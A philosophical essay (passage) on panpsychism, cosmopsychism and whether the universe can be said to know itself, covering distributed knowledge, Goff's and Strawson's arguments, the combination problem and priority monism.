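# Panpsychism, world minds and the claim that the universe knows itself

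## What it means to say that the universe knows itself

Panpsychism is the view that experience is a fundamental feature of the physical world and occurs throughout it. A related view, cosmopsychism, holds that the universe as a whole has experience. Both views have a long history and tend to come up when people speak of a universe that is aware of itself. The best-known example of such language is the astronomer Carl Sagan's sentence, "We are a way for the cosmos to know itself," from the first episode of the 1980 television series *Cosmos*, which he wrote with Ann Druyan and Steven Soter.

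A listener could take Sagan's sentence to make any of four claims:

- Parts of the universe know other parts. An astronomer who has measured the distance to a galaxy is a piece of the universe that knows something about another piece.
- Every basic part of the universe has some experience. This is panpsychism in its usual form.
- The whole universe is one subject, meaning one thing that has experience, as a person does. This is cosmopsychism.
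- Physical reality consists of information, or of acts of observation, as the physicist John Wheeler proposed.

These claims are largely independent. A materialist who thinks that experience began with nervous systems will accept that parts of the universe know other parts and deny the rest. Cosmopsychism does not require panpsychism about particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* describes two nineteenth-century thinkers, Gustav Fechner and Josiah Royce, who ascribed mind to the world as a whole but not to its smallest parts. A universe that consisted of information might contain no experience.

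Sagan almost certainly meant that parts of the universe know parts of it. In the last episode of the series, *Who Speaks for Earth?* (1980), he describes stars shining long before any living creature could admire them. Molecules then begin to copy themselves, and much later "Eyes evolved, and now the cosmos could see." He also calls human beings the "local eyes and ears" of the cosmos. On this account, mind arises late and in particular places. Yet Sagan describes the cosmos, rather than the animals with eyes, as what sees. Whether this is more than a figure of speech depends on what knowledge is and when a whole can be said to do what its parts do.

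### Experience, information, representation and knowledge

A baby in a pram who feels cold raindrops on its face is having an experience. By the definition dominant in current philosophy, a thing is conscious if there is something that it is like to be it, however simple. But the baby may have no idea of rain, and in that case it does not know that it is raining. Some philosophers hold that merely having a feeling acquaints a subject with the feeling, and that this is already a sort of knowledge. Even if they are right, the baby knows only its own feeling of cold.

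Panpsychists face the same gap between experience and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes panexperientialism, the view that experience is fundamental and ubiquitous, from pancognitivism, the view that thought is, and reports that analytic philosophers now take only panexperientialism seriously. An electron that had experience would be no more able than the baby to know anything about its surroundings, and probably far less able.

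A wet pavement makes recent rain more likely and a dry morning less likely. It carries information about the weather because the state of one narrows down the state of the other, and information theory measures by how much. Correlations like this are everywhere, whether or not anybody notices them, and they run in both directions, so the weather carries just as much information about the pavement. Knowledge, unlike information, can run in only one direction. A woman can know that it is raining without the rain knowing anything about her.

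A newspaper forecasts a dry day, but it rains. The forecast is a representation because it stands for a state of the weather and can be right or wrong about it. The wet pavement cannot be wrong in this way. If a street cleaner had hosed it down, a passer-by might have wrongly concluded that it had rained, but the mistake would have been the passer-by's. Even if the forecast had been correct, the newspaper would not have known what the weather would be, because it cannot use the information printed in it.

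A woman looks out of the window, sees the rain and picks up an umbrella. She knows that it is raining, which means she is in a state that represents the weather correctly and that she can use to stay dry or to answer a neighbour's question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* treats such knowledge as a relation between an agent, or a group of agents, and a proposition. Most philosophers would add that a lucky guess does not count as knowledge.

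Computer scientists use the word in a weaker sense. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, first require that an agent know only what is true and that its knowledge depend only on its local history, meaning the information it started with and the events it has observed since. Their agents include processors in a network. Engineers say that a sender knows a packet has arrived once it receives the acknowledgement, and that it can then safely discard the packet. The processor need not feel anything for this to be true, so knowledge in this technical sense can occur without experience, the reverse of the baby's case.

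### From a part that knows to a whole that knows

Suppose the woman at the window is the only person in her city who has noticed the rain. Does the city know that it is raining?

Some predicates that are true of a part are also true of the whole. If a woman's blood contains iron, then she contains iron, and so does the city she is part of. Containing iron always carries over in this way because a part of a part is itself a part. Other predicates do not carry over. The woman may weigh 70 kg, but the city does not, and she may be awake at four in the morning while the city is asleep by any ordinary standard.

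Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The fallacies of composition and division*, give a rule for the more favourable case in which all the parts share a property. The property passes to the whole only if it is absolute, meaning that applying it involves no comparison with a standard, and does not depend on how the parts fit together. Being wooden meets both conditions, so a chair with only wooden parts is a wooden chair. Being cheap is not absolute, since people judge chairs and planks by different standards, and a designer chair made of cheap wood can be expensive. Being poisonous is absolute but depends on structure, since sodium and chlorine are both poisonous but together make table salt. In their example of a cabinet, each minister may be resolute while the cabinet is irresolute, because the ministers want different things.

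Knowing seems to be like the cabinet's case. Suppose the city has flood gates and the office in charge of them is empty. The woman knows about the rain, but the gates stay open, and her knowledge doesn't change anything the city does. If she had phoned a duty officer who then shut the gates, it would make some sense to say that the city knew. Whether the whole knows depends on how the part that knows is connected to the rest. The argument for a knowing universe also starts from a weaker premise than van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rule, since only a few parts of the universe know anything.

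A serious reply to this is that people think with their brains, yet we say that the person, and not only the brain, knows it is raining. *The Universe Waking Up* (Milem, 2022) uses this comparison. It holds that the universe is conscious and knows things through people and other animals, in a way "similar though not identical" to the way a person is conscious because of her brain. But the step from part to whole is justified in a person because her brain affects the rest of her body, for example by moving her legs towards the umbrella stand when it rains. An astronomer's knowledge affects hardly anything else in the universe, and measuring the distance to a galaxy does not change what happens there.

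Milem makes a deliberately modest claim. The argument has two premises, that human beings are conscious and that the universe has a kind of unity, which Milem locates in the laws and patterns that hold everywhere and that produced us. It posits no mind that combines everyone's knowledge. The universe "has" consciousness in the sense that it has produced consciousness and contains it. This is hard to deny, but it means that the universe contains knowledge in roughly the way it contains iron. A stronger claim, that the universe believes whatever its parts believe, has to account for disagreement. Suppose a man in a cellar believes that the day is dry while people outside believe that it is raining. If a city held all the beliefs of its residents, it would believe both that it is raining and that it is not.

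Milem also answers a more radical worry, that there is no whole for the knowledge to belong to. The philosopher Markus Gabriel argues that to exist is to appear in some domain. A domain that included everything would have no further domain to appear in, so it could not exist. Milem replies that the universe cosmologists study is enough, and that it need not include everything in Gabriel's sense. This seems right for the claim that parts of the universe know parts of it. Cosmopsychists need something stronger, because they treat the whole as a thing with a mental life of its own.

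### Distributed knowledge

Logicians have a precise sense in which a city can know what no resident knows. In Halpern and Moses's definition, a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything each member knows would know that fact.

Suppose an engineer knows that the lower bridge floods whenever it rains in the hills, but doesn't know whether it is raining there. A walker in the hills can see that it is raining but knows nothing about the bridge. There are four possibilities: rain with a flood, rain without a flood, a flood without rain, and neither. The engineer can rule out rain without a flood, and the walker can rule out the two possibilities without rain, so only rain with a flood remains. The most common formal definition of distributed knowledge works the same way, as *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) explains. A possibility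 stays open for the group only if it is open for every member, and the group has distributed knowledge of whatever is true in all the remaining possibilities. The engineer and the walker therefore have distributed knowledge that the bridge is flooding, although neither of them knows it.

A group can have distributed knowledge before its members communicate. Galimullin and Kuijer call it a hypothetical kind of knowledge because the members could learn the fact by combining what they know, whether or not they ever do. *Comparing Knowledge* (2025) likewise describes it as potential. The woman at the window therefore gives her city distributed knowledge of the rain by herself, since anyone who knew what all the residents know would know what she knows.

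So there is a respectable sense in which the city knows, but it is a very weak one. Halpern and Moses arrange the states of a group in a hierarchy. Write D for distributed knowledge of a fact, S for "someone knows it", E for "everyone knows it" and C for common knowledge, where everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Then

C → E → S → D,

and where agents have separate memories none of the arrows reverses. Their example of the bottom rung is deadlock, in which the parts of a computer system block one another and all work stops. The system has distributed knowledge of the deadlock from the start. It still takes a detection algorithm to bring that knowledge to some particular processor. If knowledge is something the knower can use, then engineer and walker know about the bridge as a group only once they have pooled what they know.

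Pooling also has a limit. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) shows that a group can have distributed knowledge of something its members could not come to know by talking, so the description people often give, that distributed knowledge is whatever the members could learn that way, is slightly wrong. For example, Anna and her neighbour can have distributed knowledge that "It is raining and Anna does not know it," but Anna can never come to know this, because the sentence becomes false once she learns that it is raining. On Galimullin and Kuijer's account, the two can instead discover that the sentence was true before they talked.

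If the group is every knower in the universe, its distributed knowledge about the universe is enormous and includes many consequences that nobody has yet drawn. It also includes facts about who is ignorant of what, some of which would stop being true as soon as the members began pooling their knowledge. But rocks and stars add nothing unless they too are knowers, and the definition does not imply that anyone has all this knowledge. The "someone who knew everything that each member knows" is a device for stating the definition. That this someone exists, and is the universe, is a further claim that the logic does not support.

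### Nagel's waking universe

In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Nagel describes each human life as part of a long process of "the universe gradually waking up and becoming aware of itself", a line Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes in his review for the *London Review of Books*. In a passage in Closer to Truth's *Nagel's Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel argues that the failure to reduce mind to physics affects more than the study of mind, because a wider naturalistic programme depends on that reduction. If physics leaves out experience, a purely physical history of the universe doesn't explain how creatures with experience came to exist.

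Nagel is an atheist and does not want to fill the gap with a designer. *Mind and Cosmos* instead proposes a "natural teleology", the idea that besides the ordinary laws there may be principles by which things happen because they lead towards certain outcomes, including living and eventually conscious organisms. Godfrey-Smith notes that on Nagel's view basic physical processes may also have a trace of mentality.

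Of the four claims, Nagel mainly makes the modest one, that parts of the universe have come to know other parts and the whole they belong to. Panpsychism is one possible account of the raw material. Cosmopsychism does not fit because, as Milem argues, a universe that had always been conscious would not have needed human beings to wake it. Nagel's teleology is a separate claim about why knowers appeared, and Milem keeps the awakening without it. With or without teleology, the phrase "waking up" can mislead, because the universe is not awake just because some of its parts are, any more than a city is awake just because a resident is.

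### The world soul and the return of panpsychism

Nagel had used much the same image in an earlier essay to describe what he called the Platonist view. Plato himself attributed much more of a mind to the cosmos. In the *Timaeus*, a dialogue of the fourth century BCE, a divine craftsman makes the world as a single living creature, reasoning that a thing with intelligence is finer than a thing without it and that intelligence requires a soul. The world's soul extends throughout its body. It forms true beliefs about changing things and gains knowledge of unchanging ones, so Plato ascribes knowledge, and not just feeling, to the universe itself.

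The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BCE, also took the cosmos to be a rational animal. Cicero reports an argument for this from their founder, Zeno of Citium: nothing that lacks sensation can have a part that senses, and the world has parts that sense, so the world does not lack sensation. The argument attributes sensation to the whole only because some of its parts have it. A city is a counterexample to the first premise, since it lacks sensation but has inhabitants who sense.

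In the *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza argued that there is only one substance, God or nature, with no separate craftsman who made the world. Thought and extension are two of this substance's attributes. For him, a circle in nature and the idea of that circle are the same thing described in two ways, so everything in nature has a mental side. Such views reached their high point in the nineteenth century, when Fechner described a world soul of which everything is a part.

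Interest in panpsychism declined from the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this to the dominance of physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and to a general hostility to metaphysics that lasted into the 1970s. Nagel published an argument for panpsychism in 1979, when few others were discussing it. David Chalmers treated the view sympathetically in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), and since then a growing minority of analytic philosophers have taken it up, many of them because physicalists had still not produced a satisfying account of consciousness. Most of this newer work is about experience rather than knowledge. Its most common form starts from the smallest constituents of matter, whereas Fechner started from the world as a whole.

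## Arguments that all matter has some experience

Nobody has detected experience in an electron, and panpsychists do not expect anyone to. They argue that we should suppose electrons have it because this gives the best account of human and animal experience, or of what matter is. On the usual view, a stone's smallest parts have some extremely simple kind of experience, but the stone itself has none. Galen Strawson (2006), for example, argues in *Realistic Monism* that physicalists ought to be panpsychists, yet he does not believe "for a moment" that stones and tables have experiences.

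### What matter is in itself

In *The nature of the physical world* (1928), Arthur Eddington discusses an exam question about an elephant sliding down a hill. The student's calculation treats the elephant as a mass of two tons, which is a reading on a weighing machine. If its bulk or colour mattered, those would enter as readings from callipers and a photometer. Textbooks once defined mass as "quantity of matter", but their method for measuring it had no connection with that definition. Eddington concluded that physicists know how a thing with mass affects instruments and other things, but nothing about what it is in itself. Bertrand Russell had independently reached a very similar view in *The analysis of matter* (1927).

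Later philosophers turned this into an argument for panpsychism. The version that Philip Goff gives in *The Case For Panpsychism* (2017) runs roughly as follows:

1. Physicists describe only what matter does.
2. There must be more to matter than what it does. It must also have an intrinsic nature, meaning what it is in itself.
3. The only intrinsic nature we know anything about is experience, which belongs to the matter of our own brains.
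4. Without evidence to the contrary, the simplest hypothesis is that other matter has the same kind of intrinsic nature.
5. So all matter probably has some experience.

If this is right, the word "mass" refers to a form of experience, which physicists identify by its effects. In *Is Panpsychism Inconsistent with Physics* (2019), on his blog Conscience and Consciousness, Goff compares physics with an economist's equations. A symbol in those equations may stand for labour, even though the equations don't describe what people do at work. In the same way, experience would be what "mass" refers to, rather than something added to mass.

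Goff argues that there must be more to mass than what it does, because otherwise we could never find out what it is. According to general relativity, mass curves spacetime, and the curvature of spacetime affects how masses move. If mass is only whatever curves spacetime in this way, we can't know what mass is until we know what curvature is. But if curvature is only whatever makes masses move in certain ways, we can't know what curvature is without already knowing what mass is. Charge raises the same difficulty. As Eddington points out, physicists define electric force as what moves a charge and a charge as what exerts electric force. Russell also thought that there must be a limit to defining things in terms of one another.

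Philosophers called dispositional essentialists accept that there is only structure. They hold that describing how an electron would behave in every circumstance fully describes its nature. The usual objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that we understand a disposition only by understanding what it leads to. On this view, that is always another disposition, and so on without end.

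The objection is not decisive. Being a chess bishop consists entirely in having a certain role in the game. Nobody can learn what a bishop is without learning about the other pieces, but a beginner can learn all the rules together. But an actual game needs something to fill the roles, even if only the memories of two players who have no board. Many people find a world of pure structure hard to believe in for this reason, though it is much harder to show that such a world is impossible.

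The philosopher John Heil instead held that each quality of a thing is identical with one of its dispositions, as Goff (2026) explains in *Rest in Peace John Heil*. An electron's qualities would then not be something extra hidden behind its behaviour. Heil opposed panpsychism, but a panpsychist could adopt something like his idea. Hedda Hassel Mørch, for example, thinks that the feeling of pain by its nature makes a creature try to avoid it.

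The inference from experience in brains to experience in all other matter is weaker than the case for intrinsic natures. Goff likens it to physicists' preference for Einstein's special relativity over Lorentz's earlier theory, which made the same predictions less simply. But a person can look inward only at matter that has experience, since looking inward is itself an experience. She would find experience in her brain whether all matter had it or only brains did, so finding it there favours neither hypothesis, and the inference rests on simplicity alone.

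It is also unclear which view simplicity favours. *Simply Panpsychism* (2016), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, objects that Goff has direct knowledge of only one intrinsic nature, his own, so the simplest conclusion would be that he is the only conscious thing. Goff could reply that other people have brains like his. But if physical likeness is a reason for ascribing experience to them, there is much less reason to ascribe it to an electron, which is nothing like a brain.

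Intrinsic natures might also be neither mental nor physical in the usual sense. Panprotopsychists hold that matter has properties that are not themselves experience but account for it when matter is suitably arranged. To separate this from ordinary materialism, they add that someone who knew these properties of your brain could in principle work out what it is like to be you. One version, panqualityism, allows qualities such as redness to exist in matter without anyone experiencing them. The view's main weakness is that many panprotopsychists have no positive account of these properties. Eddington objected to a similar proposal, that a "neutral stuff" underlies both mind and matter, because mind is the only thing we can compare the stuff of the world with. He may be right, but it would be remarkably lucky if people already knew the nature of electrons from their own experience.

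Panpsychists often say that their view also has the advantage of giving experience a role in causing behaviour. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a mind outside the physical world has nothing left to cause. But if a pain is the intrinsic nature of a brain state, the pain arguably causes whatever the brain state causes. This argument counts against dualism, the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different things, but panprotopsychists can make much the same one.

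Neither Russell nor Eddington clearly drew the panpsychist conclusion. Feser (2022) notes in *Problems for Goff's panpsychism* that Russell was not a panpsychist. Russell thought our knowledge of the physical world is too abstract to show whether its intrinsic character differs from that of mind. He had earlier defended neutral monism, the view that mind and matter both derive from something that is neither. Tully explains in *Russell's neutral monism* that scholars disagree about whether he still held this view in 1927. Goff counts Eddington as a panpsychist, and Eddington wrote that "the stuff of the world is mind-stuff". But he immediately added that by "mind" he did not exactly mean mind, and he thought it absurd to suppose that inorganic matter reasons.

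### How experience could come from matter without it

Strawson starts from the existence of experience. His argument begins with premises that he thinks any realistic physicalist must accept:

1. Experience is real, and everything real is physical.
2. Everything physical consists of basic constituents, whether these are particles, fields or strings.
3. If something emerges from its constituents, there must be something about the constituents that accounts for it.
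4. Nothing about constituents that wholly lack experience could account for experience.
5. So at least some basic constituents have experience.

He then extends the claim that some constituents have experience to all of them. He thinks a world in which only some had experience would be as oddly divided as one in which only some existed in space and time, and he would "bet a lot" against such a division.

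Materialists often compare the emergence of experience with that of liquidity. A single water molecule is not liquid, but many together can be. Strawson replies that we can see exactly why. Molecules that slide past one another, instead of locking into a lattice, make up something that flows. This explanation involves only shape, size, mass, charge and motion, and so does liquidity itself once we set aside how water looks and feels. Properties of this kind do not seem to explain a feeling of pain.

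Strawson thinks a better comparison would be a claim that things with no size could make up a thing with size. He argues that this is absurd, and that the emergence of experience is equally absurd. An imagined critic in his paper notes that physicists often treat fundamental particles as points. Strawson answers that these particles have fields, which are extended. He openly relies on gut feeling in the more radical case of space emerging from something non-spatial, and he also calls his claim about experience an unargued intuition. Many people share that intuition, but little else supports premise 4.

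A hundred years ago many people were equally sure that life could not come from lifeless matter. Strawson replies that biologists have since explained what living things do, and that nothing else about life needed explaining, apart from experience. If a machine copied a child atom by atom, scientists could explain in detail how the copy breathed, grew and digested its food, but he says they could not explain why it felt anything. This is a real difference between life and experience, but future scientists might still find a kind of explanation for experience that nobody has yet imagined.

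*Emergent Panpsychism* (2026) states the prohibition more precisely. According to the paper, complex physical objects can emerge from simple ones because both have attributes of the same basic kind, but it would be unintelligible for one basic kind of attribute to emerge from another. This version of the argument assumes that experience and physical properties are different basic kinds, which many materialists deny.

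Physicalists' most developed reply is that the gap between physical facts and experience may lie in our concepts. A man who burns his hand and thinks "this hurts" may be thinking about the same event as a neurologist who watches his scan and thinks about the activity of certain nerve cells. He got his concept by feeling pain and she got hers by studying brains, and neither could derive one concept from the other by reasoning. Philosophers call this reply the phenomenal concept strategy. If it is correct, we should expect experience to seem inexplicable in physical terms even if experience is entirely physical.

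Strawson insists that he is talking about the things themselves, not about what humans can understand. But his main evidence for premise 4 is that we cannot see how non-experiential matter could produce experience, and the phenomenal concept strategy predicts that we would be unable to see this. A panpsychist can answer that the man's concept is more than a label. On this view, feeling a pain teaches him something about what pain is that the neurologist's description leaves out. This disagreement probably matters more than any question about emergence in general.

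Panprotopsychists accept that experience must have a source in the nature of matter but deny that the source is itself experience. Thomas Nagel's 1979 version of the argument is compatible with this view, since it concludes only that basic matter has some non-physical properties from which mental ones follow. Strawson thinks the compromise fails. He argues that calling matter "proto-experiential" means saying that it is suited to producing experience, and he cannot see what could make wholly non-experiential matter suitable. This objection relies on the same intuition as premise 4, so it gives no new reason to accept the premise to someone who does not share that intuition.

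Strawson's paper appeared with seventeen commentaries, according to Stubenberg's review of *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*. Goff, although sympathetic to panpsychism, replied that Strawson needs brute (unexplained) emergence too. If electrons have tiny experiences, it is arguably just as mysterious how these give rise to a person's experience, a difficulty known as the combination problem. Strawson admits that he must explain how larger experiences arise from smaller ones. Until panpsychists can explain this, they cannot claim to have avoided brute emergence, although they may have made it less drastic.

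### Whether experience had a beginning

The mathematician William Clifford argued in 1874 that nobody could point to the place in the line of descent where consciousness entered. He inferred that even an amoeba must have something "of the same nature with our own consciousness". William James argued in 1890 that if experience was absent at first and then appeared, its appearance was a break in nature, however slight the first experience was.

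The argument has these steps:

1. Evolution works by gradual changes to what already exists.
2. A creature either has some experience or has none, with no borderline cases.
3. So if experience had a beginning, a tiny physical change separated the first creature that had it from a parent that did not.
4. No tiny change could make so great a difference.
5. So experience had no beginning, and the matter from which life formed already had it.

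James was describing how "clear-sighted" evolutionary thinkers came to give every atom an "atom of consciousness". He then raised what is still the best-known objection to building minds from such atoms. Clifford's words about descent go back only as far as the amoeba. To extend the argument to electrons, one has to treat the origin of life as another gradual process.

Small changes can make large differences. Water that cools by a fraction of a degree can turn to ice without having been slightly frozen before. But we understand why water freezes, and nobody can yet explain why one exact arrangement of particles should be the first to feel something. The continuity argument therefore depends heavily on Strawson's. Sight, as a biological function, consists of mechanisms, which is why it could evolve gradually from things that could not see, without atoms that see a little. Experience would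 be different only if mechanisms cannot account for it.

A second way out is to deny that experience must be either present or absent. In *Panpsychism is a New Form of Creationism*, Walter Veit says this all-or-nothing view fails to take Darwin seriously. Veit, a philosopher at the University of Reading, thinks consciousness evolved because it helps animals handle difficult trade-offs. Goff has defended the all-or-nothing view. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, but it is hard to conceive of a creature that is neither clearly feeling something nor clearly feeling nothing, since even a very faint feeling would be a feeling. Perhaps this is only a limit on what we can imagine, because we can never recall a borderline state from the inside. Someone who accepts the argument also need not become a panpsychist. Michael Tye, an influential materialist, changed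 his mind on similar grounds and adopted a form of panprotopsychism.

### Illusionism and the exchange between Veit and Goff

All these arguments rest on the assumption that people have experiences and that introspection shows at least roughly what they are like. Illusionists deny this. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1991 that although there seems to be phenomenology (the felt character of experience), it does not follow that there really is any. If people only judge, falsely, that they have such feelings, then there is nothing for electrons to have in a simpler form and no emergence to explain.

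Strawson regards this denial as the strangest in the history of thought. He argues that seeming to have rich experience just is having it. This argument works only if seeming is itself felt. An illusionist can reply that "it seems to me that I am in pain" reports a judgement, and that a judgement need not feel like anything. That position is consistent, but illusionists have to explain why nearly everyone makes the same mistake, and persuade people that they have never felt pain in the sense they supposed.

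Even a milder doubt threatens the intrinsic-nature argument. Experience could be real, but introspection might give us only a rough and partly mistaken idea of it, much as touch gives us a rough idea of a table. Veit (2026), in *Alex Rosenberg vs Daniel Dennett*, describes consciousness as real, "just not the way most people think about it".

Veit and Goff argued about this in 2026. In *Is consciousness everywhere*, published that January, Veit compared panpsychists to creationists, who also take the slow progress of science as evidence that it must fail. He retold a story in which Goff assures Dennett that panpsychism is compatible with everything Dennett believes about how brains work and evolve, and merely adds an intrinsic nature. Dennett asks whether there are grants for this extra work and, when told there are, says it sounds attractive "because there's no work to do". The comparison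 with creationism is about panpsychists' motives and does not address their premises. Dennett's joke is a stronger objection, because a hypothesis that changes no prediction must explain something to be worth accepting, and whether panpsychism explains anything is disputed.

In February Veit published a longer criticism of Goff, who replied in the comments by asking whether a neuroscientist blind from birth could ever learn from science what it is like to see red. Veit answered that she could learn something about colour experience, and would be less clueless than a blind person who had never read any of the research. He thought people who study bats likewise understand better than most of us what it is like to be a bat. Goff agreed that she could learn much about the "quantitative structure" of colour experience, which would presumably include the fact that orange is closer to red than to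 green, but he denied that this would tell her what red looks like.

Goff also denied believing that introspection is infallible or that we know from the inside what consciousness is like in every creature, two claims he thought Veit had attributed to him. Rejecting them barely weakens the intrinsic-nature argument, which needs only one case in which introspection reveals something of what an experience is in itself. Veit claimed only that the neuroscientist could learn something, not that she would know what red looks like. When he published the exchange in December, in *My Debate With Philip Goff* (2026), he wrote that neither side had really won and that they had come to understand each other better.

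Veit's own dilemma is that either scientists also fail to really explain non-conscious things, or they do sometimes explain the fundamental nature of things. Goff's earlier writing commits him to something close to the first option, since he holds that physics leaves the intrinsic nature of electrons unknown. That is consistent, but it means that the incompleteness he finds in the science of consciousness is not unique to consciousness. Veit's evolutionary account also has a gap. One comment in the thread objects that explaining how bad feelings helped animals survive assumes that feelings exist.

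The wider dispute is about what science can settle by itself. *Heaven Save Us from Metaphysics in Denial*, a post on the blog footnotes2plato, criticises Veit's claim that materialism simply "falls out of our best science". It argues that scientists have models that predict well, and that getting from a model to a view about what exists always takes some philosophy. This seems right, and it applies equally to Goff's step from the premise that physics does not describe the intrinsic nature of matter to the conclusion that electrons have experience.

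### What an electron with experience would know

If these arguments succeed and an electron has some experience, it still behaves exactly as physicists say it does, because, as Goff told Dennett, panpsychism contradicts nothing in the ordinary account of how the physical world works. But a knower has to be able to use what it knows, as the woman at the window does when she picks up an umbrella. Ascribing experience to an electron does not make it able to use its states in this way.

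An electron also has few properties that could support knowledge. McGinn, in *An Argument Against Panpsychism*, lists them as mass, charge, spin and motion, "and that's about it". He infers that its mental properties would be too few to explain a human mind. The shortage matters even more for memory and representation. Every electron has the same mass and charge, and these never change, so they cannot record anything. An electron's motion and spin do change and can carry information about whatever it has interacted with. However, a wet pavement can carry information in the same way, and adding a feeling to the electron's motion would not make that motion a claim about the world that could be true or false.

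Some panpsychists have ascribed far more to the basic constituents of things. Leibniz thought that reality consists of simple mind-like substances, called monads, each carrying complete information about the entire universe. He supposed that God had given each monad a rule by which it passes from one perception to the next, and did not derive his view from the limits of physics or the difficulty of emergence.

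Eddington's claim about mind-stuff was much more modest. He wrote that it becomes conscious only "here and there", and that all knowledge comes from these conscious parts. A person's knowledge of a table begins with messages that travel along the nerves in a kind of code, which the brain sorts and decodes using inherited habits and past experience. Forces also act on an electron, but it has no means of decoding them.

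## Arguments that the universe as a whole is one mind

Suppose that Anna has a toothache and that every electron in her brain has some very simple experience of its own. The combination problem is to explain how a vast number of these tiny experiences make up one toothache. Some philosophers who doubt that anyone can solve it still hold that experience is fundamental, but they start with the experience of the universe as a whole and explain each person's experience as derived from it.

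### Why small minds may not add up

William James stated the problem in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He wrote that if a hundred feelings were packed together as closely as possible, each would remain "shut in its own skin, windowless". If a feeling belonging to the whole group did appear, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could have deduced it from the other hundred. James also imagined twelve men who each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard they concentrate, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

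James believed that nothing combines, including minds. In his view, water is only the same atoms in a new arrangement, and its new properties are their joint effects on our senses and on other substances. Chalmers replies in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* that most philosophers reject this view and think molecules exist whether or not anyone perceives them. So if James's hundred feelings are to count against panpsychism, there must be some special reason why minds do not combine.

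In 2009, Goff suggested a difference between combining bricks and combining minds. If a child stacks seven Lego bricks, there must be a tower, but seven people who each see one colour of the spectrum could surely exist without an eighth person who sees white. He later corrected this comparison in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*. Someone can deny that towers exist over and above bricks without contradicting herself, so we can conceive of the stacked bricks without a tower. Goff now thinks the difference is that we don't learn what Lego really is from our everyday idea of it, so what we can conceive about it is a poor guide to what is possible. A person who attends to her own pain, however, does grasp what pain is. If she can conceive of a group of subjects existing without any further subject, then such a group could exist. The experiences of Anna's electrons therefore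 do not by themselves guarantee that Anna exists.

Materialists can reject this argument by denying that attending to a pain reveals its nature. Most panpsychists would find this harder, because their own case relies on introspection. Many of them also reject materialism because they can conceive of an exact physical copy of a person that feels nothing. As Chalmers points out, it seems just as easy to conceive of a copy in which every particle has experience and the person has none.

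Chalmers divides the combination problem into three. The problem of subjects is the one James and Goff describe, and philosophers generally consider it the worst, according to an overview on PhilPapers. The problem of quality is that every colour, smell and pain would have to come from a few basic feelings, which is close to McGinn's complaint about how few properties an electron has. The problem of structure is that Anna's visual field seems nothing like the arrangement of cells in her brain, although on the panpsychist view her experience is what that arrangement is like in itself. Chalmers thinks a solution must deal with all three, and most proposals address only one.

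Mendelovici argues in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone* that other theorists face similar difficulties. Nobody has explained how a sound and a colour combine in one person's experience, so perhaps we are all ignorant of important facts about how experiences combine. That may well be true, but panpsychists hoped to explain how human experience arises, and appealing to unknown facts postpones that explanation.

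### Roelofs's defence of combination

The philosopher Luke Roelofs thinks that minds combine. In The Brains Blog's *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, Roelofs defends the principle that whenever a part of something has an experience, the whole has that same experience. On this view, if the members of a group have a hundred feelings between them, the group has those same hundred feelings and no additional one. Likewise, a person and their brain can both feel a toothache without there being two toothaches.

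Roelofs applies the principle without restriction, so that tables, the air in a room and the solar system are all conscious. Any whole made of things with mass has mass, and if experience is as basic as mass, it should not switch off at some point as we rearrange the matter of a brain into a table leg. To make this easier to accept, Roelofs distinguishes bare experience from the kind that comes with attention, memory and the ability to report. A table has only bare experience, while people who ask whether fish are conscious usually want to know about the richer kind.

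Roelofs responds to the problem of quality by suggesting that experiences can blend. Someone who meets two unfamiliar smells at once may notice only one new smell, and seeing orange may be a way of experiencing red and yellow together without telling them apart. A reader of the post objected that the smells might blend as stimuli, before anyone experiences them. Roelofs accepts the distinction but maintains that experiences sometimes blend too. This is possible, but deriving all human experience from a handful of feelings in particles would take much more than the blending of two smells.

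Sam Coleman's more fundamental objection, in *The Real Combination Problem* (2014), is that points of view cannot combine. Kastrup (2018), in *The Universe in Consciousness*, illustrates the argument with one small subject that sees only red and another that sees only blue. A larger subject made up of both might see red and blue, or purple, but it could not see only red and also see only blue. Roelofs can answer that the larger subject inherits the red and the blue, and that "only" just describes what each small subject lacks. For Coleman, however, being cut off from other experiences is part of what makes something a point of view, so a point of view cannot survive the loss of that isolation.

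If Roelofs is right, the universe already has every experience that anything in it has, and there is no need to start from a cosmic mind. But this does not mean that the universe knows what its inhabitants know. For the richer kind of consciousness, Roelofs has a second principle, that the whole shares in what an experience does for a part only to the extent that the experience responds to, controls and coordinates with other events in the whole. The city with the empty flood office hardly meets this condition, and the universe meets it no better when an astronomer knows something about a galaxy.

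### Priority monism and entanglement

Goff's proposal for saving combination helps explain why others gave up on the idea. He suggested that some unknown relation between small subjects might bond them into a larger one. The obvious candidate is the relation between experiences that a single subject has together. Chalmers points out that this relation seems to be transitive, so if A is bonded to B and B to C, then A is bonded to C. If it also underlies the spatial or causal relations between things, it probably links everything into one subject the size of the universe. If it is not transitive, there will be far too many subjects. To produce a subject the size of a person, the bonding would have to stop at the edge of the person's body or brain, and no basic physical relation seems to stop there.

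Cosmopsychists start from the claim that the universe as a whole is a subject of experience. Most of them adopt priority monism, the view that the whole universe is more basic than its parts. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) distinguishes this from existence monism, which allows only one thing to exist. A priority monist believes that tables and electrons exist but depend on the universe. Schaffer (2010), the best-known recent defender of priority monism, argues that the universe is like a circle rather than a heap of sand. A heap depends on its grains, but a circle does not seem to depend on its halves in the same way, since we could have drawn the line between them anywhere.

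One of his arguments is that matter might be divisible without end. There would then be no smallest parts for everything else to depend on, but there would still be a whole. His other main argument is from quantum entanglement, which two electrons are enough to illustrate. Electrons have a property called spin, which turns out to be either up or down when someone measures it along a given axis. Two electrons can be in what physicists call the singlet state:

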